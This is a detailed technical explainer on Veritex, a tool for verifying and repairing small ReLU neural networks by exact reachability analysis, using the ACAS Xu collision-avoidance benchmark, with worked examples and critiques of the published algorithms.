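# Veritex: a tool for verifying and repairing neural networks by reachability analysis

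## What Veritex does and what it must be given

Veritex is an open-source Python tool for verifying and repairing small neural networks. Xiaodong Yang and Taylor T. Johnson of Vanderbilt University developed it with researchers at Toyota's North American research arm. A typical user has a trained controller, such as a network that steers an aircraft away from other traffic, and a rule that the controller must never break. The user wants to know whether any input in a stated range makes the network break the rule and, if so, wants a changed network that obeys the rule across the whole range and otherwise behaves much as before. For both tasks, Veritex computes every output the network can produce from the stated inputs and traces the forbidden outputs back to the inputs that cause them.

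### ReLU networks and safety properties

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers by passing them through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values it receives, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which training adjusts. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU) network, the hidden units, those between input and output, apply max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

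A network with one input and three hidden units is enough to show the rest of the vocabulary. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let the hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, x − 0.50), h₂ = max(0, x − 0.51), h₃ = max(0, x − 0.52),

with the output y = 100(h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃). Up to x = 0.50 all three units output zero, and so y is zero. Between 0.50 and 0.51 the output climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1. Between 0.51 and 0.52 it falls back to 0, and from there on the three terms cancel. The graph is flat except for one narrow spike, and it consists of four straight pieces. Every ReLU network has this structure in more dimensions. Its input space divides into linear regions, and on each of them the network is a single linear formula plus a constant.

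Suppose the rule is that y must never reach 0.5. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2022), write such rules as safety properties. A safety property consists of a box of inputs I, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and an unsafe region U of outputs that the network must never produce from that box. U is the set of outputs y that satisfy a system of linear inequalities Ay + b ≤ 0, or a union of such sets. In the example, I is the interval from 0 to 1 and U is y ≥ 0.5.

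The reachable set O contains every output that the network produces from I. The network is safe on the property exactly when O and the unsafe output region U have no point in common (O ∩ U = ∅). Here O is the interval from 0 to 1, which overlaps U, so the network is unsafe. The inputs from 0.505 to 0.515 produce the unsafe outputs.

Repair takes a network that violates at least one of a list of properties and aims to retrain it, starting from its existing parameters, so that it satisfies all of them. Yang and colleagues also define a stricter version, minimal repair, which keeps the new parameters as close as possible to the old ones. They do this because even a slight change in the parameters can damage behaviour that was fine before or introduce new unsafe behaviour.

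### Why testing cannot settle the question

Testing individual inputs could easily miss the fault in the example. Eleven tests at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 all return y = 0. A hundred inputs drawn at random will all miss the unsafe stretch about 37 percent of the time. More tests make a miss less likely, but no finite number of passing tests rules out a narrower spike between the tested points.

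Because the network is linear on each region, five evaluations are enough to cover the infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1. A linear function on an interval takes its largest and smallest values at the ends, so evaluating the network at 0, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 1 gives the whole reachable set. With more input variables, the regions become many-sided solids and keeping track of them takes much more work, but the same principle applies.

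The difficulty is the number of regions. Each hidden unit is either active or at zero, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, although many never occur. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a network. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, each with three alternatives. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's alternatives, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if at least one is true and 0 if none is. One ReLU unit can therefore check one clause, and a network that adds up the results can reach the number of clauses only if the problem has a solution.

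Many verification methods avoid this work by computing an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that is certain to contain the reachable set. In the example, bounding each hidden unit separately puts h₁ between 0 and 0.50, h₂ between 0 and 0.49, and h₃ between 0 and 0.48. Combining the extremes puts y between −98 and 98. This range is correct but very loose. It proves that y never reaches 100 but not that y never reaches 2, although y in fact never exceeds 1. A tool that reported a violation because the range includes 2 would be raising a false alarm.

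Katz and colleagues define a procedure as sound if its verdicts are right, and as complete if it can always reach a verdict. Veritex offers both exact analysis and over-approximation. In *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the exact analysis as sound and complete, and the over-approximation as sound but incomplete. A user can rely on a proof of safety from either, but the over-approximation will sometimes fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

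Strictly, these guarantees hold only for exact arithmetic, but practical tools round their numbers. Katz and colleagues measured and corrected for the accumulated rounding error in their own program, but wrote that this did not guarantee soundness. "Exact" in the Veritex papers is best read with the same reservation.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Most of the evidence about Veritex comes from one benchmark, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises on horizontal turns. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is worryingly large for certified avionics hardware. According to Katz and colleagues, an array of 45 small neural networks can replace the table and takes up less than 3 megabytes.

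The system works from seven quantities. Two of them, the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds), select one of the 5 × 9 = 45 networks. N₂,₁, for example, is the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and a time of 0 seconds. The other five quantities are the network's inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), in feet
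- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the own aircraft's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the own aircraft's heading
- v_own and v_int, the two aircraft's speeds, in feet per second

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The network's choice is the output with the lowest score, not the highest as in most classifiers, so the properties are easy to misread.

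Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to prove that a continuous network has no faults. A rough calculation supports them. If one spread 1.5 million points evenly over five inputs, each input would get about 17 values, and neighbouring distances would lie some 3,800 feet apart. One of the benchmark's properties concerns only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, and such a grid would skip it entirely. (A simulated encounter passes through many inputs, so the real coverage was different, but it was still finite.)

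*Reluplex* set out ten properties, each of which applies to some of the networks:

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear-of-conflict score at most 1500 | all 45 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict does not have the highest score | 36 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead, approaching | Clear of conflict does not have the lowest score | 42 |
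| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly | Clear of conflict does not have the lowest score | 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right has the lowest score | N₁,₁ |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict has the lowest score | N₁,₁ |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn has the lowest score | N₁,₉ |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left has the lowest score | N₂,₉ |
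| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | Strong left has the lowest score | N₃,₃ |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict has the lowest score | N₄,₅ |

Property 2 matters most for what follows, because it accounts for nearly all the violations. Its input conditions are

ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145, v_int ≤ 60,

with any value allowed for the two angles. The intruder is thus at least 17 kilometres away and nearly standing still by comparison. Write y₁ for the clear-of-conflict score and y₂ to y₅ for the other four. The unsafe output region is then

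y₁ ≥ y₂, y₁ ≥ y₃, y₁ ≥ y₄, y₁ ≥ y₅.

Low scores are good, so for an output in this region "clear of conflict" is the worst of the five options. The property does not require the network to advise "clear of conflict". If the scores are weak left 1, weak right 2, strong left 3, clear of conflict 4 and strong right 5, the network advises weak left and property 2 holds. If clear of conflict is instead 5 and strong right 4, property 2 fails, although the network still advises weak left.

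Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks covered by property 2 violated it, but they report that the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which for these 36 was a turn. Property 8 is more serious. They found an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers intended to remove it by retraining. The benchmark is a fair test of whether a tool can find and remove violations. It is weaker evidence that repairing the networks would make flying safer, and none of the ten properties states that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision.

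Yang and colleagues count 35 of the 45 networks as violating at least one property. Other work reports 36, a difference Yang and colleagues attribute to numerical rounding.

### Inputs and outputs of the tool

Veritex needs a network and one or more safety properties. According to the README of the *Veritex* repository, the network should be in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks, or in the format of the PyTorch library, and the properties should be in VNN-LIB. ONNX and VNN-LIB are also the standard formats of the field's annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample rather than the desired behaviour, which can confuse newcomers. A file for property 2 therefore states the input box and the four inequalities above, and the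 network is safe if no input satisfies them all. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB came out in 2026, after the Veritex papers, so users will probably need to write properties in the older version.

From these inputs Veritex can produce:

- a verdict on each property
- the reachable set, either exact or as an over-approximation
- the complete set of inputs that lead to unsafe outputs
- plots of reachable sets in two or three dimensions
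- a repaired network, in ONNX or PyTorch format

The complete set of unsafe inputs is the least common item on this list. When Reluplex finds a violation, it returns one input that causes it, such as x = 0.51 for the spike network above. Veritex would return the whole interval from 0.505 to 0.515, and its repair method uses such sets to guide retraining.

For repair, the user also chooses the retraining settings, such as the learning rate. The basic method does not need the network's original training data, which is convenient for ACAS Xu because that data is not public. Minimal repair does need data, which Yang and colleagues obtained by sampling inputs and recording the original network's outputs.

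Veritex's exact analysis is for ReLU networks. The repository's demonstration of over-approximation also covers tanh and sigmoid, two smooth alternatives to ReLU. Veritex has a faster mode for image-recognition networks. *Reachability Analysis and Repair of Deep Neural Networks in Autonomous Systems* (Yang, 2022) describes this mode as an under-approximation that follows only selected units and computes part of the reachable set. It can therefore reveal a violation but cannot prove that there is none.

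The setup instructions in Veritex's README are for a machine with at least 32 gigabytes of memory. According to the README, Python 3.7 is the only version confirmed to work. The README also explains how to set up a Docker container, so users don't have to install that version by hand.

### Publication history

The method for computing reachable sets came before the tool. Yang, Johnson and four co-authors presented it in May 2021 at HSCC, a conference on hybrid systems. A preprint, *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, followed that August, and the paper appeared in September 2022 at FORMATS, a conference on the modelling of timed systems. According to Johnson's CV, it won the conference's Best Artifact Award, which recognises the software and materials behind a paper. The paper on Veritex, *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, appeared at a 2022 workshop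 on formal verification at the machine-learning conference ICML. Yang's 2022 Vanderbilt dissertation, with Johnson as committee chair, covers both the analysis and the repair method. In 2025 Cambridge University Press published a book chapter by Yang, Johnson and three Toyota co-authors, *Metacognition with Neural Network Verification and Repair Using Veritex*, which presents repair as a form of metacognition because the system relearns until it meets its specification. The repository has scripts for reproducing an "HSCC'23 tool paper", and the Vanderbilt lab's copy of *Veritex* has some for a "SEFM'22 tool paper", but Johnson's CV of October 2025 lists no Veritex paper at either conference.

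## Verifying a network and finding all its unsafe inputs

Veritex's exact analysis extends the five-evaluation method for the spike network to polytopes, the flat-sided solids that replace intervals when a network has several inputs. It passes the corners of the input box through the network layer by layer and cuts the box into smaller polytopes wherever a ReLU changes slope. The network is linear on each resulting polytope, so the outputs at the corners determine the outputs everywhere else in it.

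### The exact analysis

*Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence* (Yang, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) bases the method on the facet-vertex incidence matrix (FVIM), a table of zeros and ones with a row for each facet of a polytope (a face of the highest dimension) and a column for each corner. A 1 means that the corner lies on the facet. The program stores the corners' coordinates separately. The input box of an ACAS Xu network has five dimensions, so it has 10 facets and 32 corners.

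A triangle is enough to show the procedure. Let its corners be A = (−1, 2), B = (−1, 0) and C = (1, 0), and suppose that the next unit applies ReLU to the first coordinate. In two dimensions the facets are the sides, so the FVIM is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side AB | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Side BC | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Side AC | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each layer first multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. This moves the corners, but each face stays flat and keeps the same corners, so Veritex updates the corners' coordinates and leaves the FVIM unchanged.

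Veritex then processes the layer's units one at a time, in any order. Each unit acts on one coordinate, whose smallest and largest values over a polytope always occur at corners. The triangle's corners have first coordinates −1, −1 and 1, so the input to the unit acting on that coordinate ranges from −1 to 1. Programs that describe a polytope by inequalities usually must solve a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) to find each end of that range. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) lists finding where polytopes cross the units' boundaries among the main difficulties of polytope-based methods.

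The range determines the next step:

- If the unit's input is never negative, the polytope stays as it is.
- If the input is never positive, Veritex sets that coordinate to 0 at every corner.
- If the input takes both signs, Veritex cuts the polytope at 0 and handles the two pieces separately.

The triangle must be split along the line x₁ = 0. The edges BC and AC cross this line because their ends lie on opposite sides of it, and the crossings are the new corners D = (0, 0) and E = (0, 1). The ReLU leaves the right-hand piece, triangle DEC, unchanged. It flattens the left-hand piece, with corners A, B, D and E, onto the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2). The exact reachable set is that segment together with the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each piece gets its own FVIM, with a new row for the side DE, and goes on to the next unit.

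In higher dimensions the program also has to find which corners share an edge. It can do this from the FVIM, because two corners share an edge if no third corner lies on all the facets they have in common. Veritex also offers a face lattice, which stores the faces of every dimension and records which face contains which. For a tetrahedron it lists 15 faces: four corners, six edges, four triangles and the solid itself. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) cuts such a lattice by finding the edges that cross the boundary and following the containment links up to every larger face that also crosses it. Each crossed face leaves a new face, one dimension lower, on the cut. The lattice stores explicitly what can be derived from the FVIM, so it is a longer list (243 faces for a five-dimensional box).

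### Tracing unsafe outputs back to inputs

For every piece, Veritex keeps a second list of corners giving its position in the original input box. It makes each cut in both lists, so the input corners and the current corners always match one to one, even when flattening moves two corners to the same point. On the left-hand piece above, B and D both end up at (0, 0), but they remain separate entries because they come from different inputs.

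Suppose that the triangle is the whole input set, that the single ReLU is the whole network, and that an output is unsafe if its second coordinate is at least 1.5. The unsafe outputs are the top part of the segment, from (0, 1.5) to (0, 2). A is the only corner of the left-hand piece with an unsafe output. Along AB, the second coordinate of the output falls from 2 to 0 and reaches 1.5 a quarter of the way along, at the input (−1, 1.5). Along AE, it falls from 2 to 1 and reaches 1.5 halfway, at the input (−0.5, 1.5). The unsafe inputs therefore fill the small triangle with corners (−1, 2), (−1, 1.5) and (−0.5, 1.5).

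This is backtracking, and it works the same way for a full network. After the last layer, Veritex keeps only the part of each final polytope that satisfies the inequalities of the unsafe output region. Each remaining part has a matching piece in the input box, and together these pieces form the complete set of unsafe inputs. If no parts remain, the network is safe. For the spike network, the unsafe inputs form two pieces, 0.505 to 0.51 and 0.51 to 0.515, because the slope changes at 0.51.

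### How many pieces there can be

Each unit can at most double the number of polytopes, so the worst case is again 2ⁿ for n units, or about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. The real number is far smaller, partly because the network has only five inputs. The 50 units in the first layer can divide a five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, far fewer than 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵). Later layers can cut these pieces further, but many of their units will not change sign within a small piece and so will not split it.

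The exact analysis also takes much longer and produces many more output sets when the input set is larger. Yang and colleagues ran it on an image classifier while letting the colour values of a single pixel vary. A variation of 0.02 in either direction gave 42,931 output sets in 49 seconds, while a variation of 0.10 gave 2.7 million in 49 minutes.

Storing corners also limits how many inputs can vary, because a box with d varying inputs has 2ᵈ corners. Five inputs give 32 corners, nine give 512, and twenty give more than a million. The exact analysis therefore suits controllers with a handful of inputs, or images in which very few pixels vary. If every pixel in an image may change, the starting box has too many corners to store.

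### V-zono: a cheaper enclosing set

Often only a small share of the pieces can reach the unsafe region, and computing the others exactly is wasted work. V-zono, the over-approximation that *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* introduced in its preprint version, can rule out many of them cheaply because it never cuts a set. When a unit's input x runs from l < 0 to u > 0, V-zono replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a band between two parallel lines:

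ux / (u − l) ≤ output ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. The band between them has the same half-height, h = −ul / (2(u − l)), for every x. Each corner of the old set becomes two points, one h above the middle of the band and one h below. To represent both points, it is enough to store a base point on the middle line for each corner and one vector shared by all the corners.

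For the triangle, l = −1 and u = 1, so the middle line is x/2 + 0.25 and h is 0.25. The V-zono is

(−0.25, 2), (−0.25, 0), (0.75, 0), each plus or minus (0.25, 0).

Four of these six points are the corners of a trapezium. The other two, (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), lie on its lower edge and are redundant. The trapezium has an area of 2, compared with 0.5 for the exact reachable set, and it contains points with a negative first coordinate, which a ReLU cannot produce. A triangular bound would fit the ReLU graph more closely, but its sides are not parallel, so one shared vector could not describe it.

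Each unit treated this way adds one vector to the list instead of doubling the number of points, so m base points with n vectors represent m × 2ⁿ points. For an ACAS Xu network, 32 base points and at most 300 vectors describe the enclosing set. To pass the set through a layer's weights, the program transforms the base points as before and multiplies the vectors by the weights, without adding the constants.

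Suppose an output is unsafe if its first coordinate is at most −0.2. The V-zono reaches down to −0.5, so it overlaps the unsafe region even though the network's actual outputs do not. The exact analysis shows that the first coordinate is never below 0, which proves the network safe. If the threshold were −0.6, the V-zono alone would be enough to prove safety.

### Depth-first search and a flaw in its description

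The preprint combines the two methods in one search. Before the algorithm computes the next layer exactly for a polytope, it uses V-zono to enclose all the final outputs that polytope can lead to. If the enclosure does not overlap the unsafe region, the algorithm discards the polytope, which can avoid computing up to 2ᵐ sets when m units remain. Otherwise, it computes the next layer exactly and treats each resulting piece in the same way. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe region but the true outputs do not, the search takes extra time but reaches the same verdict, because the exact computation continues.

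The search is depth-first, following one piece to the last layer before it turns to the next. It therefore keeps in memory only the pieces waiting along the current path, rather than all the pieces of a layer at once.

The guarantee depends on how the program decides that an enclosure misses the unsafe region, and *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* describes this check in two conflicting ways. In the preprint's algorithm, the check returns "unsafe" if some corner satisfies all the constraints of the unsafe region, and "safe" otherwise. Taken literally, this rule is wrong, because an enclosure can overlap the unsafe region without having a corner in it. For example, let the unsafe region be y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0, and let the enclosure be the segment from (−2, 1) to (1, −2). The rule returns "safe" because neither end is in the region, but the middle third of the segment, from (−1,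 0) to (0, −1), is. A program with this rule could discard unsafe inputs and then certify an unsafe network.

The preprint's formula leads to a sound test that computes, for each constraint a·y + b ≤ 0, the smallest value of a·y + b over the enclosure. If that minimum is positive for at least one constraint, every point of the enclosure violates that constraint, so none can be in the unsafe region. The minimum is easy to find with V-zono because it is the smallest value, over all base points c, of a·c + b minus the sum of |a·v| over all the vectors v.

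On the segment above, both coordinates have a minimum of −2, so the sound test does not discard it. The test also keeps some sets that it could have discarded, which only adds computation time. For example, the segment from (−1, 2) to (2, −1) misses the region, but each constraint holds on some part of it.

The two rules give the same result when there is only one constraint, but they can differ when there are several, and the unsafe region of ACAS Xu property 2 has four. Anyone who needs a certificate from Veritex should confirm that the installed version uses the sound test.

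### Choosing a method and running it

| Method | Networks | Proves safety? | Finds violations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (FVIM or face lattice) | ReLU | Yes | Yes, all of them |
| V-zono alone | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid | Sometimes | No, an overlap may be a false alarm |
| Fast method for image networks | Convolutional networks with ReLU | No | Some of them |

The exact analysis can sometimes be used even when a network ends in a smooth function. The rocket-lander controllers in the preprint end in tanh, but their properties concern only the signs of the outputs. Since tanh never changes a sign, the exact analysis can stop just before it and check the signs there.

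The fast method is for convolutional networks, the usual design for images. It ranks the units in each layer by how strongly they affect the output, and it keeps both pieces of a cut set only for a chosen fraction of units at the top. For the other units, it keeps only the piece with more corners. In the single-pixel experiment with a variation of 0.10, selecting 1 percent of the units reduced the time from 49 minutes to 5 seconds and the number of output sets from 2.7 million to 143. Yang and colleagues report that such a sparse sample still traces the outline of the exact set well.

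For a plain verdict, the user runs one command from the *Veritex* repository. With illustrative file names, a check of property 2 looks like this:

```
python veritex/methods/verify.py \
  --property 'prop_2.vnnlib' \
  --property_name 'prop_2' \
  --network_path 'N21.onnx' \
  --network_name 'N21'
```

The user can list several properties after `--property`, with their names in the same order. To get the sets themselves, the user writes a short Python script that loads the network, turns on the options `exact_outputd` and `unsafe_inputd`, sets the input bounds and chooses `FVIM` or `Flattice` (the face lattice). Choosing `Vzono` instead gives the over-approximation. Veritex divides the work among parallel processes.

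### Speed and memory

The exact analysis is fast on small networks. According to the *Veritex* README, verifying the safety of all the ACAS Xu instances in its reproduction package takes about two minutes.

The evidence for the V-zono filter is mixed. The preprint compared the new search with the 2021 method, which has no filter, on the same networks and a 10-core desktop. The first test used 11 networks from HorizontalCAS, a close relative of ACAS Xu. Analyzing all 11 took 128 seconds with the new search and 129 with the 2021 method, and both used about 5 gigabytes of memory. The preprint attributes this to the analysis being too short for a difference to show. That is plausible for most of these networks, which took less than 10 seconds each, but not for the slowest, which took 62 seconds with the new search and 57 with the 2021 method.

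Across 15 repair runs on three controllers for a simulated rocket landing, the new search was 4.7 times faster on average and up to 6.8 times faster. The preprint gives 3.6 as the smallest speed-up, but its timings for one run (997 seconds against 3,277) work out at 3.3. Peak memory fell by 62 to 70 percent, from 36–49 gigabytes to 13–17. On the 32-gigabyte machine that the README assumes, only the new search would fit in memory.

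The filter's benefit depends on the problem, because each check requires a pass through all the remaining layers and is worthwhile only if the enclosure is tight enough to discard the polytope early.

### NNV and the current field

The tool most similar to Veritex is NNV, a MATLAB tool that the same Vanderbilt group presented at the verification conference CAV in 2020. NNV also computes reachable sets layer by layer, either exactly or as over-approximations, and its exact analysis can also find all the inputs that violate a property. The two tools differ mainly in how they store sets. NNV uses star sets, which consist of a centre, a list of direction vectors and linear constraints on how far one may move along each direction. A box with d inputs needs only 2d constraints in this form, compared with 2ᵈ corners in Veritex. However, NNV generally has to solve linear programs to find the exact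 range of a unit, which Veritex gets directly from the corners.

Storing corners, as the face-lattice method does, can clearly outperform NNV's exact mode when few inputs vary. Yang and colleagues tested both on 100 images, varying one pixel in each. The face-lattice method finished every image at all four sizes of variation. NNV's exact mode finished only at the smallest size and ran out of memory at the others, on a machine with 128 gigabytes. Several over-approximating tools were faster but mostly inconclusive. These results come from the developers of the face-lattice method and apply to the 2021 version of NNV.

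NNV has a much wider scope than Veritex. According to Ladner and colleagues, it handles recurrent networks, image segmentation and neural differential equations, and its third version adds graph networks, video and uncertain weights. It also analyses closed-loop systems, in which a network controls a physical system and its outputs affect its later inputs. For ACAS Xu, such an analysis can check whether the aircraft stay apart over time, which the ten benchmark properties do not cover. The Vanderbilt group now also offers n2v, an open-source Python successor to NNV that works directly with PyTorch, so Veritex is no longer the group's only option for users without a MATLAB licence.

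Veritex was not among the 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, so this benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best verifiers. It also solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the competition's regular track. Vibecheck, which a Stony Brook University team built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. NNV came fifth with 1,991 instances solved, and n2v came eighth with 1,677.

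Ladner and colleagues write that the best tools, as of 2025, use bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. These tools push simple linear bounds through the network and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. They don't need to list every linear region or store every corner, so they can attempt far larger networks. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs.

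α,β-CROWN is therefore a better first choice than Veritex for checking only whether a network is safe, especially on larger networks. But the competition's ranking does not show which tool would compute the complete set of unsafe inputs fastest, because a tool gets full marks for finding a single counterexample.

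## Repairing an unsafe network

Veritex repairs a network by alternating exact analysis with ordinary retraining. The analysis finds every input that produces an unsafe output, and the retraining moves those outputs towards safe ones. Veritex repeats these steps until the analysis finds no unsafe outputs.

### The repair loop

In the 2022 conference version of *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, one round runs as follows:

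1. Veritex runs the exact analysis on all the safety properties, including those the network already satisfied. If it finds no unsafe inputs, the repair is complete.
2. It collects the corners of the unsafe pieces, as pairs of inputs and outputs.
3. For each corner, it works out the nearest safe output.
4. It retrains the network for 200 epochs (passes over the data) to move the outputs at these inputs towards safety.

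The loop stops after 100 rounds even if the network is still unsafe.

For the spike network, the outputs at the corners of the two unsafe pieces are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so retraining mainly has to lower the peak at input 0.51. If retraining reduces the factor of 100 in the formula to 45, the peak output falls to 0.45, below the limit of 0.5. The next analysis finds no unsafe inputs, and the loop ends.

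Retraining could also move the spike instead of lowering it. If it shifts all three hidden units by 0.02, the spike runs from 0.52 to 0.54. The output at every old corner is then 0, which is safe, but the output still reaches 1 at x = 0.53. A program that stopped once the old corners were safe would accept this network. Veritex analyses it again, finds the unsafe inputs from 0.525 to 0.535 and starts another round.

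The safety guarantee therefore comes from the final reachability analysis, not the training loss, and it holds only if the installed version of Veritex uses the sound overlap test.

### Correcting an unsafe output

For an unsafe output y, let Δy be the shortest step to the boundary of the unsafe region. The corrected output is

ŷ = y + (1 + α)Δy,

where α is a very small positive number. The boundary itself counts as unsafe, so α carries the target just past it.

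Suppose a network with two outputs is unsafe when y₁ ≥ y₂ and produces (0.6, 0.2). The nearest point on the boundary is (0.4, 0.4), so Δy = (−0.2, 0.2). With α = 0.01, the step is (−0.202, 0.202) and the corrected output is (0.398, 0.402).

When several inequalities together define the unsafe region, an output is safe if it violates any one of them. ACAS Xu property 2 forbids outputs in which clear of conflict has the highest score. If the scores are clear of conflict 5, strong right 4, strong left 3, weak right 2 and weak left 1, the smallest correction lowers clear of conflict to 4.495 and raises strong right to 4.505. This removes the violation but doesn't change the advice, which is still weak left because it has the lowest score.

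When an unsafe region has several parts, a correction can move an output out of one part and into another, so a program must check each candidate correction against the whole region. For example, Property 7 is violated if either strong turn has the lowest score. Suppose strong left scores 1, strong right 2 and the other three options 3 each. Crossing the nearest boundary changes strong left to 1.505 and strong right to 1.495, which is still unsafe because strong right is now the lowest. The nearest safe outputs are twice as far away as that boundary.

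### The loss and the farthest unsafe output

The retraining minimises the total distance of the corner outputs from safety:

L_u(θ) = Σ ‖y(x, θ) − ŷ‖.

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and the sum runs over the corners x of every unsafe piece for every property. The experiments measure distance with the Euclidean norm (straight-line distance).

Earlier methods of this type minimise only the largest distance, which they estimate from an over-approximation. Yang and colleagues use every corner because this avoids a search for the farthest output and gives more information about the shape of the unsafe set. They also state that the corners always include the farthest unsafe output.

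When the unsafe region has a single linear constraint, the distance to safety is a linear function, so it is largest at a corner. With several constraints, this distance is the smallest of several linear functions and can be largest between the corners.

The segment used earlier to test the overlap check is a counterexample when the unsafe region is y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0. The corners of its unsafe part, (−1, 0) and (0, −1), lie on the boundary of the unsafe region, so their distance from safety is 0, but the midpoint, (−0.5, −0.5), is 0.5 away.

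If this segment were the only unsafe piece, the repair could stall. The correction formula would leave both corners in place, so the loss would be zero and retraining would have nothing to reduce. Each new analysis would find the same segment, until the hundredth round. But the error cannot make Veritex certify an unsafe network, because the loop succeeds only when the exact analysis finds no unsafe piece.

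Such stalls are probably uncommon, because an unsafe set usually consists of many pieces, and the cuts between them create corners inside the unsafe region. For example, if the network's slope changed at the midpoint of the segment, the midpoint would also be a corner. A user who encountered a stall could add the average of each piece's corners to the loss. For the undivided segment, that average is the midpoint.

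### Whether the loop must end

The repair loop is not guaranteed to reach a safe network. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) studied procedures that alternate between finding violations and removing them. They proved that such a procedure ends for linear models and single ReLU units if it always finds the worst violation, but that it can run forever for neural networks when the input set is unbounded. The question remained open for neural networks with bounded input sets, which is the case that matters for Veritex.

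They also showed why the choice of violation matters. Suppose a model computes θ − x for x between 0 and 1, and its output must never be negative. The model is safe only if θ is at least 1. Suppose each round of repair finds one violating input and raises θ just enough to fix it. If the violations found are x = 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2, then θ never passes 1/2 and the process never ends. Fixing the worst violation, x = 1, would make the model safe in one round. With θ = 0, Veritex would find this violation because x = 1 is a corner of the unsafe input region.

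Missing the worst violation seems to do little harm in practice. Boetius and colleagues compared a verifier that finds the worst violation with one that stops at the first violation it finds, on tasks that included 34 ACAS Xu repairs. Using the worst violation often reduced the number of repair rounds, but finding it took so long that repair was usually faster overall with the verifier that stopped early.

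Their positive results do not carry over to Veritex because they depend on each round removing all the violations found so far. Veritex retrains for a fixed number of epochs and may leave some in place. The 2021 preprint of *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* acknowledges that training does not always converge and that this can make a repair fail.

### Preserving the network's other behaviour

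Plain repair minimises L_u alone and needs no training data. This loss doesn't penalise changes elsewhere, so for a single property, a network that gave the same safe output for every input would have a loss of zero. Retraining guards against this only by starting from the existing parameters, taking small steps and aiming for nearby safe outputs.

Minimal repair adds a second term for the network's error on training data:

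L = α·L_u + β·L_c, with L_c(θ) = Σ ‖y(xᵢ, θ) − tᵢ‖.

Here tᵢ is the desired output for training input xᵢ, and the weights α and β add up to 1. This α is a different quantity from the one in the correction formula. Setting α = 1 gives plain repair.

Yang and colleagues define minimal repair as the smallest change in the parameters, ‖θ′ − θ‖, but L_c measures the error on sampled inputs. These measures can differ widely. In the spike network, changing the constant in h₂ from 0.51 to 0.50 lowers the output from 0 to −2 for every input above 0.52. Conversely, doubling the weights and constant going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out of it changes the parameters but not the outputs. The error on data is more useful to most users, who care about what the network does. But it covers only the sampled inputs, and the repaired network need not minimise either measure. By contrast,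 the procedure that Boetius and colleagues analyse treats safety as a strict constraint, so whenever it terminates, it has found at least a local optimum of its chosen performance measure.

The two terms can also conflict. For ACAS Xu, the training data consist of the original network's outputs, and some of the sampled inputs may be unsafe. On those inputs, L_c penalizes changes to the unsafe outputs that L_u is meant to remove. Liang, Wu and colleagues note in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) that Veritex does not separate safe from unsafe samples in advance. A user can avoid the conflict by removing the unsafe samples before retraining.

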